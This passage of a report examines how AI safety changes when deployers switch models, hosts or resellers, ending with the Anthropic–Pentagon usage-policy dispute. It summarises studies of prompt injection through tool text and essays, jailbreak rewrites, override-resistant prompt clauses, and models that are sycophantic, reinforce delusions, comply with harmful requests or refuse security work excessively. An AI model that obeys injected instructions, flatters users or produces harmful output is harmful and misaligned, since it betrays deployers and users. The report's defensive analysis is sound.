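The best recent comparison is *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer. It tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions, running each test five times. In some tests, a user asked the model to break a rule in the system prompt. In others, text returned by a tool contained an instruction the user had not given. Most of the models ran through LiteLLM, the gateway software, so the test resembles what happens when a deployer changes the model's name. The table shows how often some of the models followed the higher-ranking instruction.

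| Model | System prompt against user | User against tool text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Developers have since released newer models, but the differences between the models tested are large enough to matter. Grok 4.20 and Opus 4.6 have almost equal results in the first column and very different results in the second. A deployer who checked only whether users could override the system prompt would wrongly think the two interchangeable for a product that also reads web pages or emails.

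When nothing in the conversation conflicted, the models passed 96.6% of the tests with system rules and 98.3% of those with tools, so the low scores don't mean that the models were generally incapable. A deployer might miss the problem because a demonstration with cooperative users would look fine on nearly any of these models.

On average, models followed restrictions on topic and opinion 93.8% of the time but obeyed a ban on using any tools only 53.2% of the time. The dosing rule is closest to a topic restriction, so it is probably among the easier rules to enforce. Tool bans would matter more to a company whose assistant could place orders.

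McCauley and colleagues compared three versions of the same rules and found that stronger wording helped up to a point. The models passed 78.3% of the tests when the rules were stated plainly. Adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised this to 93.2%. The strictest version also prescribed the exact refusal to give, and the average fell to 85.0%. DeepSeek V3.1 dropped from 88.6% to 41.1%, while Qwen 3 improved from 70.6% to 82.0%.

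Some of DeepSeek's failures on the strictest version may have been refusals in the wrong words, because a model had to both obey the original rule and give the scripted refusal to pass. DeepSeek's drop may therefore be less alarming than it looks, but refusals in the wrong words would still be a problem for a deployer whose software counts refusals by searching for the script.

Some models don't prioritise the system prompt over the user's instructions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models with conflicting system and user instructions about formatting, wording and style. Some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and for others the source of the instruction made no difference. In the Gemma 4 family, the system message had more influence on larger models, so switching to a smaller, cheaper model from the same developer could make a deployer's rules less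 effective.

One of the eight, Llama 3.1 8B, usually followed the user. The researchers raised its compliance with the system message from 13.2% to 53.0% by adjusting its internal activity, though they tried this on only four conflicts. A deployer who rents a model through an API can't do this and has to rely on wording. The study also leaves open whether the same mechanism governs conflicts over safety.

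### Safety prompts tuned on one model

Many deployers write prompts meant to make a model safer and test them on the model they use. In *AEGIS*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2025) measured how well one such prompt transferred to other models. The prompt was for automatic essay grading at National Taiwan University, where students had tried to get full marks by hiding instructions in their essays, and it told the model to detect those instructions. The researchers improved the prompt over eight rounds on GPT-4.1-mini, with one process writing better attacks and another writing better defences, then tested it unchanged on other models.

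Researchers tuned a prompt for GPT-4.1-mini, which detected 84% of the attacks in 143 essays with hidden instructions. With the same prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 98%, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 39% and GPT-4.1-nano 15%. GPT-4.1-nano comes from the same provider as GPT-4.1-mini, so staying with one provider would not have preserved the protection.

The failure would have been easy to miss. On 100 honest essays, GPT-4.1-mini gave the right verdict 89% of the time, while Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-nano scored about 100% because they rarely flagged any essay, honest or not. If the university had switched to one of these weaker detectors, honest students would have had fewer complaints, but most of the cheating would have gone undetected.

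Liu and colleagues also tuned prompts on the other models directly. After four rounds, Flash-Lite detected 89% of the attacks, so most of its weakness came from a prompt that didn't suit it. GPT-4.1-nano reached only 34%, which suggests that the model itself wasn't capable enough. A deployer can rewrite an unsuitable prompt but has to replace a model that isn't capable enough.

In *SafeRedirect*, Pan, Wu and Yao (2026) found a similar spread with a different defence. The defence is meant for professional tasks that can be completed only by writing harmful text, such as producing examples to test a content filter. A short passage in the system prompt tells the model to let the task fail, reply with one fixed word and leave the blanks unfilled. They tested the same passage on seven models through OpenRouter, with 300 tasks for each model.

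Without any protective prompt, the models produced seriously harmful text in 71.2% of cases on average. The protective prompt lowered the average to 8.0% and improved every model, but the remaining rates ranged from 0.0% for GPT-5.2 and 0.3% for GLM-5 to 17.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 26.7% for MiniMax M2.7. A more general instruction to check requests for harm and refuse if necessary lowered the average only to 55.0% and did not help on Grok 4.1 Fast.

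Pan and colleagues then removed parts of the passage to see which ones mattered. The table shows the share of tasks with a seriously harmful answer.

| Version of the prompt | Grok 4.1 Fast | Kimi K2.5 | MiniMax M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4.0% | 3.0% | 26.7% |
| Without permission to fail | 49.3% | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| Without the fixed reply | 81.7% | 2.7% | 40.3% |
| Without the order to leave blanks unfilled | 3.0% | 23.3% | 50.3% |
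| No protective prompt | 90.7% | 82.3% | 69.3% |

An engineer using Kimi K2.5 could delete the fixed reply to shorten the prompt, test the result and find no loss. If the gateway later sent the shortened prompt to Grok 4.1 Fast, that model would give harmful answers to about four in five of these tasks. Wording that looks redundant on one model can be the main protection on another, so a deployer with several models should test each one before trimming a shared prompt.

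### Rewriting a prompt for a new model

Prompts can need repair even when the deployer stays with one provider. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case at Tursio, whose search product turns plain-English questions into database queries. Each question triggers an average of 33 language model calls. Tursio built its prompts for OpenAI's GPT-4-32k, where they passed all of the company's tests, but they passed 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview and 98% on GPT-4.1.

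OpenAI had warned in its guide to GPT-4.1 that the model followed explicit instructions more closely and inferred unstated rules less often, so Tursio's engineers spelled out the rules that the older model had inferred. In one simplified example, a prompt with two formatting rules grew to eight rules, a required output format and several worked examples. The rewritten prompts passed all the tests on GPT-4.1. The engineers also collected 110 questions for use in future migrations, which they may have to do quickly because OpenAI gave a year's notice before shutting down GPT-4-32k but only three months for GPT-4.5-preview.

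These tests measured whether the product worked, not whether it was safe, and all three models came from OpenAI. Deployers also tend to notice a broken database query, because a test fails or a customer gets an error, but they notice a weakened safety rule only when someone challenges it. They therefore have to include prompts that challenge these rules in their tests before switching models.

Like Tursio's old prompts, the dosing rule leaves too much open to interpretation. One model might take "dosing" to include any harmful concentration. Another might read it literally, withholding the dangerous dose in milligrams but giving the lethal concentration in air. A third might refuse to tell a customer how to dilute a disinfectant. To work more consistently across models, the rule would need to name the substances, define the forbidden information and specify what the assistant may offer instead,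 such as the product's safety data sheet. It would also need to state that a customer's claims about their job don't change the rule, much like the clauses that raised scores in HiddenLayer's tests.

### Whether the gap is closing

A shared specification would solve part of the problem. OpenAI has placed its Model Spec in the public domain, so any developer may adopt it. If several did, gateways could map roles more reliably, and deployers would know what happens when two instructions have the same rank. But OpenAI and Anthropic already agree that the deployer outranks the user, and OpenAI acknowledges that its own production models don't yet fully follow its specification. The wide spread in HiddenLayer's results is therefore probably due more to training than to disagreement about the rules.

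Better training helps. After the contest described above, GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score against human testers who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Guo and colleagues have released the training tasks, so other developers can use them. Researchers are also finding cheaper ways to produce such data. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) gives a model two conflicting text-processing instructions and runs a small program for each to produce the right and wrong answers automatically.

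The training lowered GPT-5-Mini's win rate against an older OpenAI model on realistic questions from 71% to 66%, and its score for how well users would like its style from 46% to 40%. These drops are modest, but customers are more likely to notice them than to notice that the model keeps following a rule under pressure. The model's score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%.

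On average, open-weight models follow instruction priorities less reliably than closed ones. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, open-weight models followed the system prompt over the user 78.6% of the time, compared with 88.7% for closed models. They followed the user over conflicting tool text 55.5% of the time, compared with 79.3%. A deployer moving from a closed model to a cheaper open one should therefore expect weaker adherence to these priorities, especially if the product reads outside text. However, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B followed the system prompt more reliably than Claude Opus 4.6. If the supplies company chose a model like that as its standby, the standby could follow the dosing rule more reliably during an outage at A than the usual model does on an ordinary day.

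## How much does measured safety change with the model or the route to it?

Before relying on its standby, the supplies company might look for published test results. These come from two easily confused kinds of comparison. Some researchers test one model through different routes, such as its provider's chat app and its API. Their results matter if the company keeps A's model but changes host, or if its staff judged the model by trying the chat app. Other researchers put the same questions to different models, which is the relevant comparison when the gateway falls back to B.

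### Chat apps and APIs

In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the starkest difference between routes. They wrote one account of about 120 words, in which an upset person describes being hurt in a quarrel over a borrowed possession. They gave it to models from four companies, 30 times by each of three routes: a recording sent through the API, a recording played to the voice app, and text typed into the chat app. The table shows how many of the 30 responses asked whether the user was safe or hurt, and how many told the user to get medical care.

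| Company's model | Asked about safety: API | Voice app | Text app | Advised medical care: API | Voice app | Text app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 22 | 23 | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| Gemini | 0 | 8 | 28 | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| GPT | 0 | 15 | 4 | 30 | 21 | 30 |
| Grok | 0 | 4 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 30 |

No model asked about the user's safety when accessed through the API, though each did in at least one app. All the API responses still advised medical care, which the voice apps often failed to do.

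Factors other than the route may explain part of the difference. For three of the four companies, the API and the apps used different models; Google's API used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and its app used Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 5 had the same name on every route, but Anthropic's API does not accept audio, so the researchers sent a transcript with measurements of the speaker's voice. The GPT app responses came from a work-oriented mode of ChatGPT. The study also used only one scenario and no system prompt. A deployer's product would normally have a system prompt, which could tell the model to ask.

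In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.3 Instant in ChatGPT with the matching API model on 401 multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from BBQ, which tests for social stereotyping, and others from SafetyBench, which tests whether a model recognises unsafe or biased behaviour. They asked each question three times through each route, both with and without web search, and collected 4,812 responses.

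| Test | ChatGPT, no search | API, no search | ChatGPT, with search | API, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 79.1% | 81.9% | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| SafetyBench | 85.9% | 88.5% | 84.4% | 80.6% |

The API was slightly more accurate than ChatGPT without search, but ChatGPT was more accurate on SafetyBench with search on. The BBQ differences were small enough to be chance. These scores measure knowledge about safety, and a model that can identify abusive language might still write it on request. The model declined to answer only six times, so the audit can't show whether ChatGPT and the API differ in what they refuse.

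*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and in the chatbot app, using nine tests. Scores were 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. Most of the tests measured general ability, but the largest gap was in *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers gave each model two versions of a personal dispute, with the blame reversed, and checked whether it sided with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points better through the API than in the app. The researchers could not confirm that both routes ran exactly the same model.

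Other studies found differences in both directions. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), three of four models were more sycophantic in the app than through the API. On one measure, DeepSeek was more sycophantic through the API (82.3%) than in the app (43.0%). *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far models endorsed a pseudoscientific claim. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 27 points higher through the API than on the web, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 21 points lower.

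Long conversations also gave mixed results. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with another model playing a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, through the API as in the chat app. In the app, it also referred users to outside help 40 times as often. The difference was smaller for ChatGPT-5, which did slightly worse in the app. These figures are rough because each condition had only 14 conversations.

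Refusals are more relevant to misuse, but there is less evidence about them. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* cites an earlier finding that the web apps of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 moderated sensitive prompts, such as hate speech, more strictly than their APIs. This could be because the providers add filters or instructions to their own apps. A deployer whose staff had tried only the web app would expect protections that its own API-based product lacks.

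### Hosts and resellers

Safety might also change when an open-weight model moves to another host, but the best data on hosts concern service quality. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* measured price, speed, context length (how much text a model can take in at once) and error handling in late 2025. It says that hosts may add different safety layers, but it did not test how any host handled a harmful request.

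They found that some hosts return the wrong status code or an empty error message when a request fails. This still affects safeguards, because a gateway that relies on those codes to tell an outage from a refusal could make the wrong decision.

A deployer that uses an unofficial reseller may not get the model it asked for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. The resellers offered models such as GPT-5 without documenting where requests went. The researchers tested eight models at each of three popular resellers by comparing their answers to a fixed set of questions with those of known models.

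Eleven of the 24 matched a different model from the one advertised. At two resellers, "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. One reseller's "GPT-5-mini" looked like the full GPT-5, so not every mismatch was a downgrade. In a trial where the researchers knew the true model, the method wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time. At that rate, fewer than one false mismatch would be expected among the 24, so substitution probably explains most of the mismatches.

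Zhang and colleagues also measured safety, by disguising harmful requests in four ways and having a model score how harmful the answers were. With one disguise, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 on Google's API and about 0.67 at the resellers. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean the resellers had better safeguards, because a less capable model may fail to understand a disguised request. The same resellers' "Gemini 2.5 Flash" got about 37% of medical exam questions right, compared with 84% on the official API. With another disguise, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 on OpenAI's API and 0.04 at one reseller.

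The problem persists with newer models. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, using factual questions that the real model answers correctly and cheaper ones tend to miss. The answers differed from the official API's at seven of the ten resellers that undercut official prices, and at two of the ten that charged the same or more. When the researchers retested 35 combinations of reseller and model 11 to 18 days later, seven had changed from pass to fail or the reverse, so a single check would not have been enough.

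These tests measured whether the service was faithful, not whether it produced harmful answers, but two findings bear on safety:

- Four resellers returned requests to use a tool even though the researchers had turned tools off. None did so in the second round. An application that obeyed such a request might take an action the deployer had forbidden.
- Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for the same request. The extra tokens could be hidden instructions added to the prompt, or just different accounting. Wu and colleagues could not tell which.

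A dishonest service could also replace the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) explains that this is hard to detect because honest hosts also change how a model writes, for example through default system prompts or settings that control randomness. Zhang and colleagues' definition of a reseller excluded the documented channels discussed earlier, such as Bedrock and OpenRouter, so the failure rate they found does not cover those services.

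### Different models on the same test

Differences between models are often larger. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,200 hazardous prompts from AILuminate and 440 from SORRY-Bench, two standard collections. The table shows the share of answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 judged unsafe.

| Models | AILuminate | SORRY-Bench |
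|---|---|---|
| Three commercial models, through APIs | 2.5–4.3% | 3.4–5.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct, open-weight | 9.8% | 3.9% |
| Small open-weight Qwen and Llama models | 10.8–21.8% | 5.7–19.3% |
| VibeThinker-3B, open-weight reasoning model | 18.3% | 14.5% |
| Two open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters | 54.5–55.2% | 53.6–58.2% |

OLMo 3, a free model, matched the commercial models on one test but had more than twice their unsafe rate on the other. The open-weight models in the study had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the larger ones a deployer would consider as a replacement for Claude or GPT. The comparison also used only one answer per prompt, and VibeThinker-3B gave no final answer to more than a third of the AILuminate prompts.

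Tests that use only plainly worded requests make some models look safer than they are. When Latif and colleagues rewrote harmful requests in 20 styles, one Qwen model's compliance rose from 13.1% on the original requests to 91.5% under the most effective style. Measured safety also depends on settings. Turning on extended reasoning in Qwen3 models raised the unsafe rate by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, though the smallest increase could have been chance. A gateway that drops or translates a reasoning setting might therefore change a model's safety even though the weights stay the same.

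*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared many more models, as controllers for a robot that looks after patients. The median violation rate was 23.7% for 26 closed models and 72.8% for 46 open-weight ones. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old closed model from OpenAI, had a rate of 93.3%. Knowing whether a model is closed or open-weight is therefore much less useful for judging that particular model than for predicting averages.

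CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested larger open-weight models. It found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American reference models and allowed help with developing cyberattacks. According to a July summary from CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026), GLM-5.2 may resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI has tested. That could be a real improvement, since in an earlier evaluation published by NIST, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models.

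The nonprofit SaferAI found an even sharper contrast, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cybersecurity test. A legitimate security firm might see Claude's refusals as a reason to switch models.

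The gap in safeguards matters more because GLM-5.2 is capable enough to be useful. The UK's AISI found that it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on narrow cybersecurity tasks. Some official evaluations measure only this kind of ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for instance, focused on what Kimi K3 could do, so a deployer can't use it to compare refusals.

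An overall score can also hide the risk that matters to a particular product. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), five open-weight models complied with 14.7% of requests related to human trafficking and 85.7% of requests to design surveillance. Llama 3.3 refused every request about environmental crime but complied with about half of those about surveillance. The supplies company would need results on biology, preferably from questions like the ones its customers ask.

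Staying within a model family may reduce the change in measured safety. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusals and harmful compliance varied less between generations of one family than between families. On a test of hateful language, Llama models produced harmful text less than 0.12% of the time across several generations. But a new version can also come with different safeguards around it, as Opus 5.5 did, and a test of the weights alone would not detect that difference.

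### Why a score does not carry over to another route

A test through an API measures the combined effect of the model's weights, any hidden instructions, the settings and the provider's filters. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested 18 models on biology prompts, recommends interpreting its results as properties of the access path, not of the weights. Nearly all of Anthropic's strict refusals carried the same safety-policy code, which suggests that they came from a common mechanism rather than a separate judgement by the model each time.

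In the earlier example of the supplies company, A's classifiers blocked 60 of 100 harmful requests, and its model refused 35 and answered 5. A test through A's API would therefore report that 5% of harmful requests succeed. If the company then used the same weights somewhere without the classifiers, the figure could be anywhere from 5%, if the model refused all 60 blocked requests, to 65%, if it answered them all. The original score is consistent with either result because the classifiers hid how the model would have handled those 60 requests.

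Matching the visible settings may not close the gap between the API and the app. Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chat apps' behaviour through the API by adding publicly circulated system prompts, but the average size of the gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the settings for randomness and reasoning didn't reliably help either. The rankings of the seven systems also matched only partly between routes, with an average correlation of 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order. On BBQ, GPT-5.4 Thinking did better than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API but worse in the app.

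Scores also go out of date. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model name two months apart and found that its behaviour had reversed. Scores can also depend on the auditing model. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest for concerning behaviour with both auditing models, but its score was 1.02 with Anthropic's and 1.9 with OpenAI's. A deployer that compared one model's score from the first audit with another model's score from the second could mistake a difference between auditing models for a difference between the models tested.

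### Testing a switch directly

The claim that switching erodes safety is about products, so the most direct test would measure one application before and after a switch. None of the studies above did this. HiddenLayer's tests and the essay-grading study, discussed earlier, came closer by keeping instructions fixed while changing the model, but they did not follow a working product through a change of provider. The supplies company could run such a test in five steps:

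1. Keep the system prompt, catalogue search, tools and filters the same, and change only the model service.
2. Send the same harmful and harmless conversations through the finished product on A and on B in the same week, so that an unrelated update is less likely to affect the comparison.
3. Repeat each conversation several times. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), between 6.7% and 12.0% of prompts got unstable decisions from small open-weight models when only the random seed or temperature setting changed.
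4. Have graders who don't know which model answered judge how much real help each answer gives. Counting refusals is not enough, since half of the models in *RefusalBench* partly complied with some dual-use requests.
5. Adapt the prompt and filters to B, then run the test again.

The fourth step would show how much protection the company loses by changing a setting, and the fifth would show how much of that protection careful engineering restores. The company should also test the automatic fallback separately.

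The number of prompts needed depends on the size of the difference. If A answers a share *p* of harmful requests and B a share *q*, a standard approximation for the number of prompts per model is:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With *p* at 5% and *q* at 20%, the company needs about 72 harmful prompts for each model. If B answered 7% instead of 20%, it would need about 2,200. Waiting for customers to send harmful questions would be too slow, because at 10 a month, collecting 72 would take more than seven months for each model.

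One company's result would also be weak evidence about deployers in general. Some move to a safer model, while others want fewer refusals and so tend to choose a more permissive one. A study of the overall effect would need to follow many real switches, including upgrades within one provider, and record why each deployer switched.

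## Does a usage policy bind a customer who can leave?

Tests can show the supplies company how B's model answers, but B's usage policy determines what customers may do with it. B can cut off a customer who breaks the policy, but this threat is weaker when the customer has another model ready. A customer who dislikes a rule can also leave without breaking it. The US military left Anthropic in 2026 because the company would not lift two limits on military use of Claude.

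### How the rules reach a deployer

A usage policy applies even when the model would comply with a request. Anthropic's policy covers "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). So some of its bans reflect doubts about the model's reliability as well as the customer's intentions.

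A deployer that buys from a provider accepts the policy directly. If it buys through a host or gateway, the rules pass along a chain of contracts in which the provider binds the host, the host binds the deployer, and the deployer has to bind its own users. The military got Claude through such a chain, with Anthropic's partner platforms agreeing to a version of the policy for military work.

Each policy covers only the requests that its provider's model handles. Suppose provider A forbids customers from letting its model approve sales of hazardous reagents without a human check, and provider B has no such rule. The supplies company could keep using A for customers' questions and send the approvals to B without breaking either contract. A's rule would keep A's model out of those decisions, but the sales would still go ahead without a human check.

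With automatic routing, the company would not know in advance which policy applied to a request. It would have to follow the strictest policy in the pool or limit which models the router could choose.

### Detecting and punishing a breach

Providers use the classifiers and account monitoring described earlier to look for breaches, and can warn, suspend or cut off a customer. However, many rules concern a customer's purpose, which may not be clear from the text of a request. A request to summarise 500 people's messages could come from a market researcher or from an agency spying on its critics.

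Sometimes the provider cannot see the requests. The military used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers. It had a monitor that scored the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The court called the policy for military work "a purely contractual limit". Once the model was running on the military's systems, Anthropic could not read the prompts, change the model or shut it down.

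Anthropic could still have complained, gone to court or declined to supply the next version, but only if it had found out about the breach. The developer of an open-weight model is in a similar position when a deployer runs the model on its own machines.

| | Claude on Anthropic's own API | Claude Gov on military systems | Open-weight model on the deployer's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on use | Standard usage policy | Looser policy with two firm bans | Whatever the licence contains |
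| Can the developer monitor use? | Yes | No | No |
| Can it block a request? | Yes | No | No |
| Can it cut off access? | Yes | Only to future versions | Only to future versions |

Some open-weight models come with standard software licences, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, that don't list forbidden uses. Other developers write their own terms, as Meta does for its Llama models, whose licence includes an acceptable use policy. A deployer who breaks that policy may be in breach of the licence, but Meta has no account to suspend. If the supplies company ran a model under the MIT licence, the remaining limits would be the law and whatever rules the company set for its own customers.

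### The two uses Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon agreed in its contract to follow Anthropic's usage policy, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By January 2026, the military version of the policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But it still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human intervention.

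In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

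The surveillance ban matters most where the law permits surveillance. Suppose the law let an agency buy records of where millions of Americans had been. Under an "all lawful uses" contract, the agency could use a model to build a profile of each person from those records. Anthropic's ban would forbid this even though no law did.

The Pentagon held that the military, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a critical supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said in a court declaration that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time for an exception to one of the bans. The worry is reasonable, since a commander may not have time to negotiate with a company. Amodei replied that the bans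 covered broad areas of use and gave Anthropic no part in operational decisions.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept or be designated a *supply chain risk*, a label that lets the government keep a supplier's products out of its systems on security grounds. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he added that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

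Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

One reason Michael gave for the designation was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use. This episode shows that enforcing a policy by contract alone is also difficult because a provider that cannot monitor a customer may have to ask questions to learn about a breach, and the customer may treat the questions as a threat.

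### The replacement suppliers

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks. OpenAI said it had asked for limits like Anthropic's on both uses, and it later revised the deal (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash from its staff and the public.

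Anthropic's and OpenAI's military terms on mass surveillance of Americans therefore ended up closer than the dispute suggests. Anthropic's ban was in place from the start, while OpenAI strengthened its terms after signing. But similar wording does not guarantee the same protection, since one contract may define surveillance more narrowly or ban only what is already illegal. The Pentagon also adopted xAI's Grok, and if Hegseth was right about the other vendors, xAI had not asked for such limits.

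Some of the military's contractors were already prepared to change models. Lockheed Martin said it would look to other providers and expected little disruption because it was "not dependent on any single LLM vendor for any portion of our work". Anthropic would have had little leverage over Lockheed, which could have moved the work elsewhere if Anthropic had threatened to withdraw Claude over a breach of its usage policy.

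But Lockheed was following a government order and had not complained about Anthropic's terms. Its statement was also a forecast, made within days of the order. The statement supports the claim that multi-homing makes leaving easier, but not that customers with several suppliers demand looser rules.

Government contractors also have a reason to keep models interchangeable, because a government ban can pass down a chain of contracts too. Mayer Brown explained in March that the standard clause for one type of exclusion order requires contractors to check for new orders at least every three months and report any use of a banned product within three business days. These duties extend to subcontractors at every level. Such orders cover only federal work, so a contractor might need to remove Claude from a military product while keeping it in a commercial one.

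### How hard Claude was to replace

The Pentagon was much less prepared than Lockheed. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on its classified networks. A source close to Palantir, the company that hosted Claude there, told Scientific American that swapping the models was simple. Moving the integrations built around Claude was harder, because engineers had to disconnect each one separately and any replacement needed security approval. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes many months.

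Kahn also warned that people who had learned to spot Claude's mistakes might miss the different mistakes of a new model. The risk would be greatest early in the transition and would exist even if the new model were just as accurate. The same could happen at the supplies company if its staff review answers before customers see them.

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff up to 180 days, until about the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved, including everything on Maven, a Palantir system for analysing military intelligence. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Michael called relying on one model a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because the leading model changes so often. Michael also said that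 Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both.

The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, about a month late. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), citing the BBC, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. A week later, Palantir's technology chief said the replacement had not affected operations, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). Both he and Michael had reasons to describe the change as a success, and neither gave test results. Still, the timetable shows that a very large customer with unusually strict security rules could replace a deeply embedded model in about seven months.

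### Where the dispute stands

The government designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

| Law | Court | Ruling | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3252, on buying for national security systems | Federal district court, Northern District of California | 27 August: set the designation aside | Anthropic's victory could still face appeals |
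| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Federal appeals court, D.C. Circuit | 25 September: upheld the designation, 2–1 | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

The California court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system, and the judge found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. But she held that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier. An earlier order in the case had suspended the government's measures without requiring the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

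The 2018 law defines risk more broadly. The D.C. Circuit's majority held that it covers any person who might manipulate a product so that it stops working as the customer needs. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had argued that it could not switch off a deployed model. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever.

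The two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. If that ruling stands, a supplier's refusal to loosen its usage policy can help justify excluding it as a security risk. Judge Henderson warned in dissent that Anthropic's replacement would face the same pressure to agree. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

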